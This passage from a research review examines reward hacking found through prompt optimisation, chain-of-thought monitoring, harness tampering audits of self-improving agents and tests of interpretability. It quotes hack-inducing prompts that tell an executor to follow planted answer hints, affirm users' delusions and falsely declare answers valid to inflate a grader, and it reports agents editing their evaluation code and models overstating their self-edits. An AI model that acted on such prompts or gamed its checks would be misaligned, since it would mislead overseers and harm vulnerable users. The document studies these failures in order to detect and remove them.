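In all three settings, prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hack more consistently than the chains of thought of models that hacked about as often. The gap was widest in Word Chain, where recall among systems with hacking rates above 60% was 0.93 for prompts from the Suggest Hacking versions and 0.01 for chains of thought.

In Targeted Sycophancy, recall for chains of thought was 0.45 among the models that hacked most. In Hinted MMLU, 603 of the 632 prompts that GEPA found contained the hack. The gap between prompts and chains of thought was smaller there, because Qwen3-30B-A3B often mentions a hint even before training, whether or not it follows the hint.

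The instructions are usually blunt. A prompt for the black-square hint tells the executor to pick the marked option and adds that this "overrides all facts, logic, and Question text". The best prompt for Targeted Sycophancy divides users into "The Believer" and "The Skeptic", and gives the signs of each and a separate way to respond to each. The best Word Chain prompt tells the executor to state "Valid." confidently for every connection. It had a proxy reward of 0.63, a true reward of 0.24 and a hacking rate of 92%. These figures imply that its chains would have earned only about 0.40 without the commentary, so the confident assertions seem to have inflated the grader's marks considerably.

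False alarms were uncommon. Depending on the setting, 78% to 87% of the prompts that the judge flagged had executor hacking rates of at least 40%. Hinted MMLU was unusual in that 30 of its 56 prompts with hacking rates of 20% or less still contained the hack, mostly because the executor did not reliably follow the instruction.

These results depend on GPT-5's judgements of whether a response hacked and whether the text stated the hack. Two people independently labelled 120 of the cases it judged, covering both questions. GPT-5 agreed with them 88% of the time, and they agreed with each other 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.76 between GPT-5 and the people and 0.85 between the two people.

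Biddulph and Carroll had Claude Opus 5 re-judge 500 chains of thought and 500 prompts. It disagreed with GPT-5 on 18.0% of the chains of thought but only 4.2% of the prompts. In one unclear case, the model noted that the user had said the answer was A, tried to understand why, and eventually chose A without ever giving the user's opinion as its reason. If Opus 5 were always right, recall for chains of thought among the most frequent hackers in Targeted Sycophancy would rise from 0.45 to about 0.75. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that the prompts would still do clearly better, but their advantage would be much smaller than in Word Chain.

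Recall also counts each hack separately, which suits a monitor that has to catch individual bad answers. A developer who wants to know whether a model has learned to hack at all may need only one clear admission. If 1% of chains of thought mentioned the hack, independently of one another, reading 300 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. The mention may be vague, and reading one prompt is far less work. But the gap between 0.93 and 0.01 exaggerates how much a patient reader of chains of thought would miss, since the practical advantage of prompts is partly that they save effort.

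### Deleting the hack

Once a hack is in the prompt, a developer can take it out, which Biddulph and Carroll call prompt sanitisation. They used Gemini 3 Pro in place of a human editor. It received the optimised prompt and a description of the hack, with instructions to remove every part that could cause the hack and leave the rest alone. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy changed as follows:

| Part of the prompt | Before | After |
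|---|---|---|
| Deciding how to respond | Depends on the user's "TRUST LEVEL" | The same for every user |
| Signs of trust | Using AI suggestions "as-is" or without checking them | Absent |
| Signs of scepticism | Checking AI advice with professionals or supervisors | Absent |
| Trusting users | "AFFIRM ENTHUSIASTICALLY", with support from spiritual traditions and Jungian psychology | Absent |
| Sceptical users | "REJECT COMPASSIONATELY": show empathy, deny that there is scientific evidence, explain the psychology, recommend professional help | Now applies to everyone |

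The remaining text is easy to follow, but it isn't ready for general use. It covers all "metaphysical, spiritual, paranoid, or existential questions", so a student with an ordinary question about free will might get sympathy and a referral to a therapist. The experiment couldn't reveal this, because every user in it had a delusional or speculative belief. Biddulph and Carroll warn that maximising their true reward wouldn't be good in practice.

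Across the three settings, sanitisation generally lowered the proxy reward and the hacking rate and raised the true reward. For Word Chain they give exact averages, including results for a sanitiser that received only a general definition of reward hacking:

| Word Chain prompts | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 0.392 | 0.470 |
| Sanitised, with the hack described | 0.492 | 0.247 |
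| Sanitised, with a general definition | 0.412 | 0.434 |

The table also shows where the improvement came from. In Word Chain, a response either hacks or contains genuine self-criticism, so

true reward = (chain quality + 1 − hacking rate) / 2

Solving for chain quality gives about 0.25 before sanitisation and 0.23 after the sanitiser removed the described hack. The whole gain in true reward therefore came from the return of self-criticism, and the chains stayed about as good as before. This fits the claim that sanitisation preserves legitimate performance, at least at the level the optimised prompts had reached.

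Other prompts contained little legitimate advice to preserve. One shortened prompt for Hinted MMLU instructed the executor to copy the answer from the grading code and to use a fixed format. After sanitisation, only the formatting instruction remained.

Without a description of the hack, the sanitiser did almost as well as with one in Hinted MMLU and Targeted Sycophancy, but it removed very little hacking in Word Chain. It left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it hadn't been told that every user had asked for a critique. Alone, that instruction could be a harmless preference for short answers. Biddulph and Carroll reply that a person could read the whole prompt and decide what is acceptable. That person would still need to know what users ask for, so the review should include examples of the task.

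### Shorter prompts and trained teachers

To cut instructions that had no effect on the reward, Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro divide each prompt into pieces, such as sentences and list items. In each of 20 rounds, the model proposed five sets of pieces to delete, after seeing the length and score of every version so far. The method returns the versions that no other version beats on both length and reward. These are the shortest versions that kept at least 90% of the original proxy reward:

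| Prompt | Length in characters | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hint in grading code | 742 → 208 | 0.90 → 0.87 |
| Hint in an earlier conversation | 1,504 → 646 | 0.86 → 0.80 |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 3,537 → 1,927 | 0.83 → 0.76 |
| Word Chain | 1,787 → 663 | 0.63 → 0.65 |

The Word Chain prompt scored slightly higher after losing most of its advice on finding connecting words but keeping the instruction to call every connection valid. In every setting, prompts could be shortened by more than half and still keep 95% of their reward and describe the hack just as often.

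Shortening a prompt also tests which instructions matter, but it has the same weakness as deleting one sentence at a time. The long prompt for the earlier-conversation hint gives its central rule twice, in ordinary sentences and in pseudocode. The shortened version keeps the pseudocode and drops the sentences, which may well have worked on their own.

Biddulph and Carroll also used prompt optimisation to describe what a model had learned from reinforcement learning. They trained a teacher on the task until its reward levelled off. They then gave the optimiser the teacher's answer and reward alongside the untrained executor's, and had it write instructions meant to make the executor behave like the teacher. This raised the final proxy reward in Word Chain by a statistically significant 0.177. It produced no significant gain in the other two settings, although Targeted Sycophancy had only nine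 runs of each version, too few to rule out a gain.

Also showing the optimiser the teacher's chains of thought never helped significantly, and in Word Chain the average reward fell by 0.112. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that the chains of thought may have confused the optimiser. Since the chains of thought didn't help, the method could also work on a teacher that writes no reasoning. But the resulting prompt is another model's description of the teacher's behaviour, and the teacher may not follow the same rules.

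### Objections and replies

The researchers chose hacks that a model can carry out without writing out its reasoning, because they expected prompts to have the biggest advantage there. For exploits that need planning, as many in coding do, they expect prompts to be only about as informative as chains of thought. Other evidence also suggests that the need to reason matters. In one of Duzan and Cooper Stickland's settings, detection rose from 12% to 51% when models had to connect several facts before they could act on the irrelevant detail, but the monitor still missed about half the cases. Yan and Hewitt's monitor also did poorly on a coding task where models learned to submit programs that failed some of the tests. Prompts might therefore help with more than the simplest hacks, though nobody has shown this directly.

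A more serious objection is that three of the four versions of GEPA included an instruction to write hacks into the prompt, so high recall could mean only that the optimiser followed that instruction. Biddulph and Carroll address this by examining the plain version, without that instruction, separately. In Hinted MMLU, its recall was almost the same as with the instruction. In the other two settings, plain GEPA found the hack much less often, and only one run in each reached a hacking rate above 60%. Recall for the prompts from the Word Chain run was 0.32, which is better than the 0.01 for chains of thought, but about two-thirds of the hacks still came from prompts in which the judge found no statement of the strategy.

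The evidence that ordinary optimisation reveals its hacks therefore comes mainly from Hinted MMLU, where the loophole is a visible hint that names an answer. Biddulph and Carroll add that the ability to direct an optimiser towards hacks is itself an advantage, with no direct counterpart in reinforcement learning. This is a good argument for using the method to find flaws in a reward before training a model on it, but it doesn't help a developer who has a log from an ordinary run and wants to know whether the prompt contains a hack. The optimisers seemed reluctant to propose hacks unless instructed to, which probably reduces hacking in ordinary runs but also makes hacking harder to study.

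An optimised prompt can also leave out a hack that the executor already uses by habit, as in the early version of Word Chain, where the executor omitted self-criticism under almost any prompt. Biddulph and Carroll expect a prompt to mention a useful hack only if the executor would otherwise use it less often than the reward favours. The untrained executor sometimes followed hints and agreed with delusions, but the optimised prompts generally still described both strategies. Even so, a developer who wants to learn whether a reward encourages a hack should start with an executor that rarely uses it.

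Text can also encourage a hack without describing it. Most of the examples that Biddulph and Carroll found were remnants of sanitised prompts:

- The description of the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often.
- An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience.
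- In the early version of Word Chain, one prompt banned weak connections and also required every chain to have three words. The executor usually wrote a three-word chain with a weak connection and kept quiet about the weakness.

Hacking was lower with the remnants than with the full prompts. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice that such lines look odd or unnecessary. That seems likely for the grading script, but the two rules about word chains look like sensible quality standards, and a reader would have to see some outputs to realise that they conflict.

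In two of the three settings, no optimised prompt matched the reward from reinforcement learning. The trained models had learned something that the prompts did not capture, which could include other ways of hacking. Biddulph and Carroll expect developers to combine prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning, and they suggest that a system with several prompts could hold more information than a single prompt. Readers who discussed an early draft online proposed repeating the search with different random seeds to see whether it finds the same strategies each time. They also proposed training the executor to behave as it does under the sanitised prompt, so that it would not have to process a long prompt. This would lose much of the benefit of prompt optimisation, because the learned behaviour would again be in the weights.

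### From the instruction to the executor's reasoning

Sanitisation gives causal evidence that the deleted instructions contributed to the hacking. The experiments give much less evidence about how the executor applies an instruction, or when it will ignore one. In the setting with the fake earlier conversation, optimised system prompts told the executor to repeat its previous answer, but the user's message told it not to anchor on that answer, and the executor often failed to follow the system prompt. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the user's sentence, the average reward under one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87, and it reached 0.98 on the questions with hints. Someone who read only the system prompt would have expected nearly that much hacking even with the user's sentence in place.

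The prompts for Targeted Sycophancy list signs that a user trusts AI too much, and the executor does treat the two groups of users differently. Here too, it is unclear whether the executor is judging trust in AI, as the prompt instructs, or reacting to any sign of credulity. Researchers could test this with a user who never questions a doctor's advice but always checks what an AI recommends. If the executor supported this user's delusions too, the prompt would mislead readers about which users the system puts at risk.

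The executor's chain of thought is weak evidence on such questions, even when it agrees with the prompt. Yan and Hewitt attribute their low detection rates to models reasoning mostly about what their input contains, so their remedy adds a description of what the reward favours to the input. To find one, a language model looks at answers with high and low rewards, proposes descriptions, and keeps one that raises an untrained model's score. This search is close to a round of prompt optimisation. They then train the model with the description in place, and its chains of thought begin to mention the flawed reward openly. Monitorability improved by 24 or 42 points, depending on the measure.

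That is useful for detecting hacks, but a model that mentions a strategy after reading about it may only be repeating its input. Biddulph and Carroll found that giving their judge the executor's chain of thought along with the optimised prompt did not improve recall. One reader of their early draft suggested comparing the activations of the trained model with those of the prompted executor instead, using a sparse autoencoder to describe the difference. This could suggest what reinforcement learning had taught the model that the prompt left out. Researchers could then add it to the prompt and test whether the executor behaved more like the trained model.

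## Audits of systems that rewrite their own instructions

Biddulph and Carroll built their loopholes on purpose, so they knew what to look for in the optimised prompts. Someone reading the history of an ordinary run doesn't know whether it contains a problem. Researchers have begun to audit such histories, mostly from self-improving agents. These agents edit their own harness (the prompts, tools, memory and program code around a language model) and usually leave the model's weights unchanged.

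The harness may include the code that runs the tests and stores the scores. Editing that code can raise the recorded score, or make the record unreliable, without improving the agent. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) calls this harness tampering. It classifies each case by the stage where it occurs (running an agent, evaluating it, selecting versions, recording results or passing material to later rounds) and by which of seven obligations it breaks, such as keeping records accurate or results complete. Neither label depends on the model's intent or on whether the edit helped the agent, so a case of tampering is not evidence that a model meant to cheat.

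### Testing auditors on planted edits

Real histories of changes aren't labelled, so they can't be used to measure how many problems an auditor misses. Wang and colleagues therefore took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had GPT 5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each. Both edits in a pair went in the same place and appeared to serve the same purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Since the same model wrote both, an auditor couldn't succeed just by recognising its style.

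In one test, the auditor judged whether particular lines were tampering. In another, it had to find the tampering itself and name the stage and the obligation. These are the results for five of the auditors, in percent:

| Auditor | Correct on marked lines | Tampering found | Harmless edits flagged | Stage named correctly | Obligation named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 84.2 | 9.4 | 53.3 | 55.2 |
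| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 86.7 | 9.3 | 49.2 | 61.3 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6 | 74.9 | 6.3 | 40.2 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0 | 24.8 | 0.2 | 15.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5 | 83.4 | 81.2 | 49.7 | 59.2 |

The trained Qwen model found most of the tampering only because it flagged nearly everything. The best auditors were much more selective, but they were worse at classifying tampering than at detecting it. Part of the gap arises because a missed edit counts as wrong on both labels, stage and obligation. Even so, the figures imply that Luna named the right stage for only about 54% of the edits it found, and the right obligation for about 61%. A developer can undo a bad change without knowing its type, but needs the type to decide which earlier scores or records to distrust.

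### Problems in published histories

Wang and colleagues then used Luna, which cost about 3% as much as Sol on the search task, to read the published histories of five systems. ADAS designs new agents, AFlow searches for better workflows, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code. HyperAgents can also edit the component that proposes its edits. ScientistOne is an automated research system whose agents can change the workspace where they do their tasks, but it doesn't evolve its own harness.

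| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Average findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These are Luna's findings, not confirmed cases, although Wang and colleagues checked a sample by hand. False alarms are more likely when a change contains many edits. If Luna had a 6.3% chance of flagging each harmless edit, independently of the others, it would flag at least one in 48% of changes with ten such edits. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms than the planted harmless edits, which closely matched real tampering. But Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering, and natural cases may be harder or easier to spot. The true rates could therefore be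 higher or lower than those in the table.

To measure persistence, Wang and colleagues traced each best agent back through its parents. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still active in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. This doesn't show that the tampering helped those agents get selected, and agents would also inherit anything flagged by mistake.

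The systems also seemed to have different kinds of problems. For example, 59% of the findings in HyperAgents concerned evaluation, while the largest share in ADAS, 42%, concerned how agents are run. These shares are less certain than the counts because they depend on Luna's labels.

The developers had made these histories easy to inspect. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe their archive as "a traceable lineage of modifications for review" and report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. The audit doesn't contradict this, since a record can be faulty without malice. In a separate experiment, they found that an agent with a perfect score hadn't solved the underlying problem. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also released their logs for auditing, but warned that such systems may eventually evolve faster than people can audit them.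 These histories are useful only if someone examines them, and model auditors may be the only practical way to examine long ones.

The record of how a system was changed can contain evidence that the finished system lacks. In *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), language models improved other agents by training them and editing their harnesses. An auditing agent read each complete history, including tool calls, file access, network logs and the origins of the training data. The researchers then checked every violation it flagged. When they confirmed cheating, they set the trained weights aside and scored the original model with the final harness. A violation during training can affect the weights and leave no trace in the harness, so an auditor who saw only the finished harness could miss it.

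### Models that write their own system prompts

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) studied edit histories in which every edit has a stated reason. Six models from 2024 and 2025 started with an empty system prompt and tools for rewriting it. Each model drafted a prompt, tried it in test conversations, then adopted it with a written justification or declared that no further change was needed. In each run, the model was told to become better, to become happier, or to do whatever it liked. Each model had three runs per instruction, for a total of 54. The models chose which prompts to keep without an outside score, whereas GEPA drops an edit that fails to raise the score on its batch.

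The models' explanations often greatly overstated their edits. Grok-4 once added "health literacy" to a list and called the new prompt "a genuine step forward". GPT-4o's 50th version of its prompt kept the same eight sections and mostly swapped adjectives and headings, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". GPT-4o described these changes as progress in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation.

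To find out whether such edits changed the models' behaviour, Stroganov compared answers from before and after an edit:

1. Take a question that the model had used to test the new prompt.
2. Have the model answer it once under the old prompt and once under the new one.
3. Show both answers, without saying which is which, to the same model running under the old prompt, and ask which is better.
4. Swap the order of the answers and ask again. If the verdict changes, count the answers as indistinguishable.

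The study made 76 comparisons, all from runs with the instruction to become better. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available. In 16 cases the old prompt was empty, so the comparison was between a model's first prompt and its default behaviour:

| Model | First prompt: better / worse / indistinguishable | Later edits: better / worse / indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 1 |
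| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | 4 / 3 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 / 2 / 0 | 3 / 6 / 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 19 |

Across the five models, later edits produced a better answer in 9 comparisons, a worse one in 11, and an indistinguishable one in 40. The histories describe nearly all of these edits as improvements, so the stated reasons should not be taken at face value.

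The samples are too small for firm conclusions about individual models. GPT-5.1's later edits lost six of the nine comparisons with a clear verdict. If the old and new prompts were equally good, the edits would still lose at least six about a quarter of the time. The two Claude models stopped so early that they made only three later edits between them.

GPT-4o's result is also hard to interpret. A judge that chose at random would give the same verdict in both orders about half the time, but GPT-4o's verdict changed in all 20 comparisons, so it must have been choosing largely by position. The answers may have been equally good, or GPT-4o may be a poor judge of such answers. Stroganov's second judge was the same model without a system prompt, so it may share the bias. A judge from another model family, tested first on pairs where one answer is known to be better, would help separate the two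 explanations.

Stroganov searched 631 justifications, evaluation notes and declarations for any sign that a model had considered sampling noise, and found none. The search relied on set phrases, so it could have missed unusual wording. No model repeated a test to check whether an apparent gain was luck. Stroganov's own comparison is also vulnerable to chance, because it uses one answer per prompt for each question. Swapping the order of the answers controls for the judge's preference for a position, but not for an unusually good or bad answer.

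The values stated in the prompts were also more consistent than any measured effect. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, and GPT-4o kept these terms in a run of 101 versions. Stroganov measured these values in the text of the prompts, not in the models' behaviour. Each model's final prompts were also slightly closer to the values that model expressed with no system prompt than to those other models expressed. A line about honesty may therefore describe a habit the model already had, and deleting it might change nothing.

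Sensible edits can have little effect. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes one agent's edits as rational and well motivated, but reports only marginal gains. It attributes the small gains to edits that "memorize fixes rather than distilling strategies", and says a competent agent could work out most of these fixes itself during a task.

### What a complete history leaves open

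Restoring an agent's old prompt may not restore its old behaviour if the agent also has a memory. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, replaced a cautious self-description in GPT-4.1 mini's prompt with a decisive one, and let the agent build up memories of users who preferred quick, confident answers. On five test tasks, a judge's average score for the decisive style rose from 2.0 to 7.0. Restoring the cautious description lowered it only to 5.4, so 68% of the shift remained. The experiment was small and had no control agent that met the same users but kept the cautious description throughout, so the memories alone might have caused the shift. Either way, an auditor who checked only the visible prompt would have expected the old behaviour.

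Audits also need to check the feedback that drives the edits. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that manipulated feedback can lead prompt optimisers to produce unsafe prompts.

Auditors can learn more by changing the system than by reading about it. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, disable the shortcuts they detect in an optimised harness and test it again. They also give the original harness as much computation as the optimised one uses. If S is the score, the total gain divides into three parts:

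S(optimised) − S(original) = [S(optimised) − S(shortcuts disabled)] + [S(original with extra computation) − S(original)] + [S(shortcuts disabled) − S(original with extra computation)]

The first bracket measures overfitting to the benchmark, the second measures the benefit of extra computation, and the third is the remainder. In 21 settings with significant gains, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computation for 14%. In one household-task benchmark, a harness raised the score on the search tasks from zero to 100% without ever calling the language model, so the score contained no information about the model's reasoning.

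The method removes only the shortcuts that the auditors detect, so its estimate of overfitting is a minimum. In two coding settings, the auditors found no overfitting and no benefit from extra computation, so the whole gain could have been general improvement. Yet both optimised harnesses did worse than the originals on new tasks. Undetected overfitting or chance could explain this. A clean audit therefore can't show how many problems remain.

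A record of events also doesn't explain why the executor behaved as it did. *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents* (2026) reports that, in one system, every persistent failure occurred after the agent retrieved a memory from an earlier failure. The memories may have misled the agent, or difficult tasks may have produced both the memories and the new failures, so the paper calls the link an association. Rerunning the same tasks without those memories would test whether they contributed to the failures, but it wouldn't show how the model used them.

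## Evidence needed before calling a system interpretable or controllable

A developer who calls an optimised system interpretable or controllable may be claiming any of five things. They appear here roughly in order of how much evidence they need:

| Claim | Test | Comparison | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can inspect the history | Rebuild the final prompt and its scores from the log | The deployed prompt and the stored outputs | A version is missing, or something differs from the record |
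| A gain comes from a particular edit | Run the prompt with and without the edit on new examples | Repeated runs of one prompt, and edits that don't change the meaning | The gain is no larger than in the comparison |
| A reader can predict behaviour on new inputs | Readers predict the executor's outputs | Readers who see examples but no prompt or log | The prompt or log doesn't improve their predictions |
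| The explanation is faithful to the internal process | Alter the components that the explanation names | Equally large changes to other components | The output doesn't change as the explanation implies, or changes just as much in the comparison |
| Editing the prompt changes behaviour as intended and changes nothing else | Remove or reverse an instruction | The original prompt run again, and an irrelevant edit of the same length | The intended change doesn't happen, or other behaviour changes more than in the comparison |

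A later claim can be true of a system even if some of the earlier ones are not. For example, readers might accurately predict the behaviour of the shop's executor from its final prompt even if the log were lost.

### Replaying the history

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a way to check that a record is complete. Nakajima's software, ActiveGraph, records every rule, tool call, model response and output in an append-only log. To replay a run, the software repeats each step but takes the model's responses from the log. In strict mode, it compares the new sequence with the old one and reports the first difference. A successful replay doesn't show that the model would respond the same way again, because the responses come from the log.

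The software can also copy a run up to a chosen point, change one thing and continue with live model calls. With the shop's search, a developer could branch off before round 1, withhold the refund rule and see which prompt the search finds instead. Live responses vary, so the developer would also need several unchanged branches for comparison. Nakajima suggests using such branches to evaluate an agent's changes to itself, but the paper reports no measurements of a self-improving agent and no evidence that the procedure leads to better agents.

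Official documents also separate records from explanations. The EU's AI Act has one article on automatic logging in high-risk systems and another giving people affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation. NIST, the US standards agency, published principles of explainable AI in 2021. One of them, explanation accuracy, is that an explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output. A log that replays perfectly could still contain stated reasons that fail this principle.

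### Attributing a gain to an edit

The best of many prompts can look better by luck, so attribution needs new examples and a measure of ordinary variation. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, provide a good model. AskALCF answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. A second part of the system diagnoses why an answer failed, for instance because of missing documentation, a poor search or a bad prompt. The researchers improved these diagnoses by editing the rules and prompts behind them:

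1. Experts gave the correct diagnosis for 150 answers. The researchers froze this reference and kept 52 of the answers out of the design process.
2. Before testing an edit, they named the cases it should improve and the cases that should stay the same.
3. They also tested a null edit, which changed the wording but not the meaning, to measure how much the diagnoses varied anyway.
4. They accepted an edit only if the named cases improved and the others stayed stable.

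They accepted three edits and rejected nine. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 answers, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 held-out ones. The null edit changed 9 of 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another, with only two changes in common. Without that comparison, a developer might have credited a useless edit with several corrections.

The procedure is more convincing than the result, because a net gain of five correct answers on the held-out set could be partly luck, and about two-thirds of the reference diagnoses came from a single expert.

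To find out which part of a longer prompt matters, a developer can remove each passage in turn and also test each one alone, as *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* did with its logic-puzzle prompt. Testing passages alone helps to reveal instructions that duplicate each other, which removal can miss.

### Tests with human readers

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that evaluations of interpretability largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed experiments with people instead, including forward simulation, which is the prediction test described earlier, and counterfactual simulation, in which a person works out what would have to change in the input to produce a different output. They also allowed tests without people, but mainly where human experiments had already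 validated the measure. The perplexity score that Patel and colleagues used as a proxy for readability would need such validation.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran prediction tests with 32 trained undergraduates and took four precautions:

- The explained examples were separate from the test inputs, so an explanation could not give away the answer.
- The students first made predictions without explanations, which gave a baseline.
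- The model was right on half the inputs and wrong on the other half, so knowing the correct answer didn't help.
- The students had to predict every output, including those that the explanation didn't seem to cover.

In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's output for an edited input. Most of the five explanation methods had no clear effect. LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple formula, raised accuracy by 11 points on data about people's incomes. Another method, which compares an input with similar known cases, raised it by about 10 points in the counterfactual test. The paper reports 20 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one significant result. The estimates were also uncertain, typically by around 10 points either way, so the study may have missed useful methods. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered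 correctly.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, extended counterfactual tests to explanations that language models write. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it also thinks penguins can fly. The researchers asked the model such follow-up questions and calculated

precision = follow-up answers that match the reader's inference / follow-up questions on which the explanation implies an answer

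GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84% on yes-or-no questions of general knowledge. Precision had almost no correlation (0.01) with how convincing people found them. However, the main experiment didn't test readers without explanations, so it couldn't measure how much the explanations helped.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers, first without and then with its explanations. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help users, but a gain of 14 correct answers in 700 may be due to chance. Some participants changed a right answer to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. For example, an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs led one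 participant to predict wrongly that the model would call police work dangerous.

### Language models in place of readers

Because human studies are expensive, many researchers let language models make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains a model for this purpose. In the largest recent study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, five models predicted the answers of 18 others on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. If A is the accuracy of the predictions, the measure is

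normalised gain = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

The explanations delivered between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement, depending on the model. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to a wrong answer.

The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is grounds for caution about the reasons stated in a log, which usually come from a separate model. However, an optimiser sees more of the executor's outputs than a single answer.

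Results from model predictors may not carry over to people. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model and the human participants made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that predictors may do the task themselves. On several data sets, the predictors matched more than 70% of another model's outputs without seeing any explanations or examples, although always giving the correct answer would have scored 50%. When the researchers replaced the category names with neutral labels, the best "explanation" just revealed the hidden names. The predictors were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might use explanations better. Even so, a model that reads the shop's refund rule could sort the emails by its own judgement and only appear to have learned from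 the prompt.

### Studies of prompts, and an experiment still to run

No published study appears to have tested whether reading an automatically optimised prompt, or its log, helps people predict the executor's outputs. Two studies come close. In *Promptimizer* (Wang, Yurechko and Zhang, 2025), 16 social media users compared automatic optimisation with a version that let them guide the edits. All preferred the guided version for revising their filters, and they rated its changes as more interpretable. Hase and Bansal's results cast doubt on whether such ratings show understanding.

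In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked people to predict how a chatbot would behave under their own system prompt. Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, such as how sycophantic or formal it would be. This suggests that even the author of a prompt may misunderstand its effect. However, the researchers compared the predictions with a measure based on the model's activations, which may differ from how the chatbot behaved.

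The shop could run the missing experiment with 100 new emails, 50 that the executor sorts correctly under the final prompt and 50 that it sorts incorrectly. If the executor is right 84% of the time, finding 50 mistakes would take about 310 emails. The shop should run each email through the executor several times, since people can't predict an answer that changes from run to run.

All readers would see ten other emails with the executor's answers, then predict its answer to each of the 100 and rate their confidence. One group of 40 would get only the examples, a second would also get the final prompt, and a third would get the final prompt and the full log. The results might look like this:

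| Material | Correct predictions out of 100 | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 55 | 2.9 |
| Examples and final prompt | 67 | 3.6 |
| Examples, final prompt and log | 68 | 4.4 |

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two groups of 40 has a standard error of 8 × √(2/40) ≈ 1.8 points, and the experiment would detect a true difference of 5 points about 80% of the time. In these invented results, the prompt improves scores by 12 of a possible 45 points, or 27%. Adding the log raises scores by one more point, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to 4.5, but makes readers much more confident. The shop could say that the prompt helps people predict the executor, but would have no good evidence that the log helps further.

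Another group could read a log with the stated reasons swapped between rounds. If they predicted just as well, the reasons would add little. A group given a shortened prompt could test Biddulph and Carroll's suggestion that shortening makes prompts easier to review for safety. If the executor wrote replies to customers, readers couldn't predict the exact words. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) instead checks whether the pieces of information a reader expects appear in the output.

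### Prediction and the internal process

Mayne and colleagues treat predictive gain as a measure of faithfulness, but it measures only how well an explanation matches behaviour. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* found that similar behaviour can hide internal differences. Faithfulness alone is also not enough, because, as Chen and colleagues note, a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful explanation that people can't use.

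*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests, many of which alter the input and compare the outputs, don't suit explanations that models write about themselves. Interventions inside the model give more direct evidence.

### A control test for one instruction

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether they could change AskALCF's behaviour by editing its prompt. The assistant often asked users to clarify a question when it already had enough information, so they edited the prompt to reduce this. They ran the original prompt twice and the edited one once, on 288 questions and with two models:

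| Model | Prompt | Asked for clarification | Should have asked but didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Original | 145 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Original, repeated | 128 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Edited | 101 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 | Original | 69 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 | Original, repeated | 68 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 | Edited | 37 | 24 |

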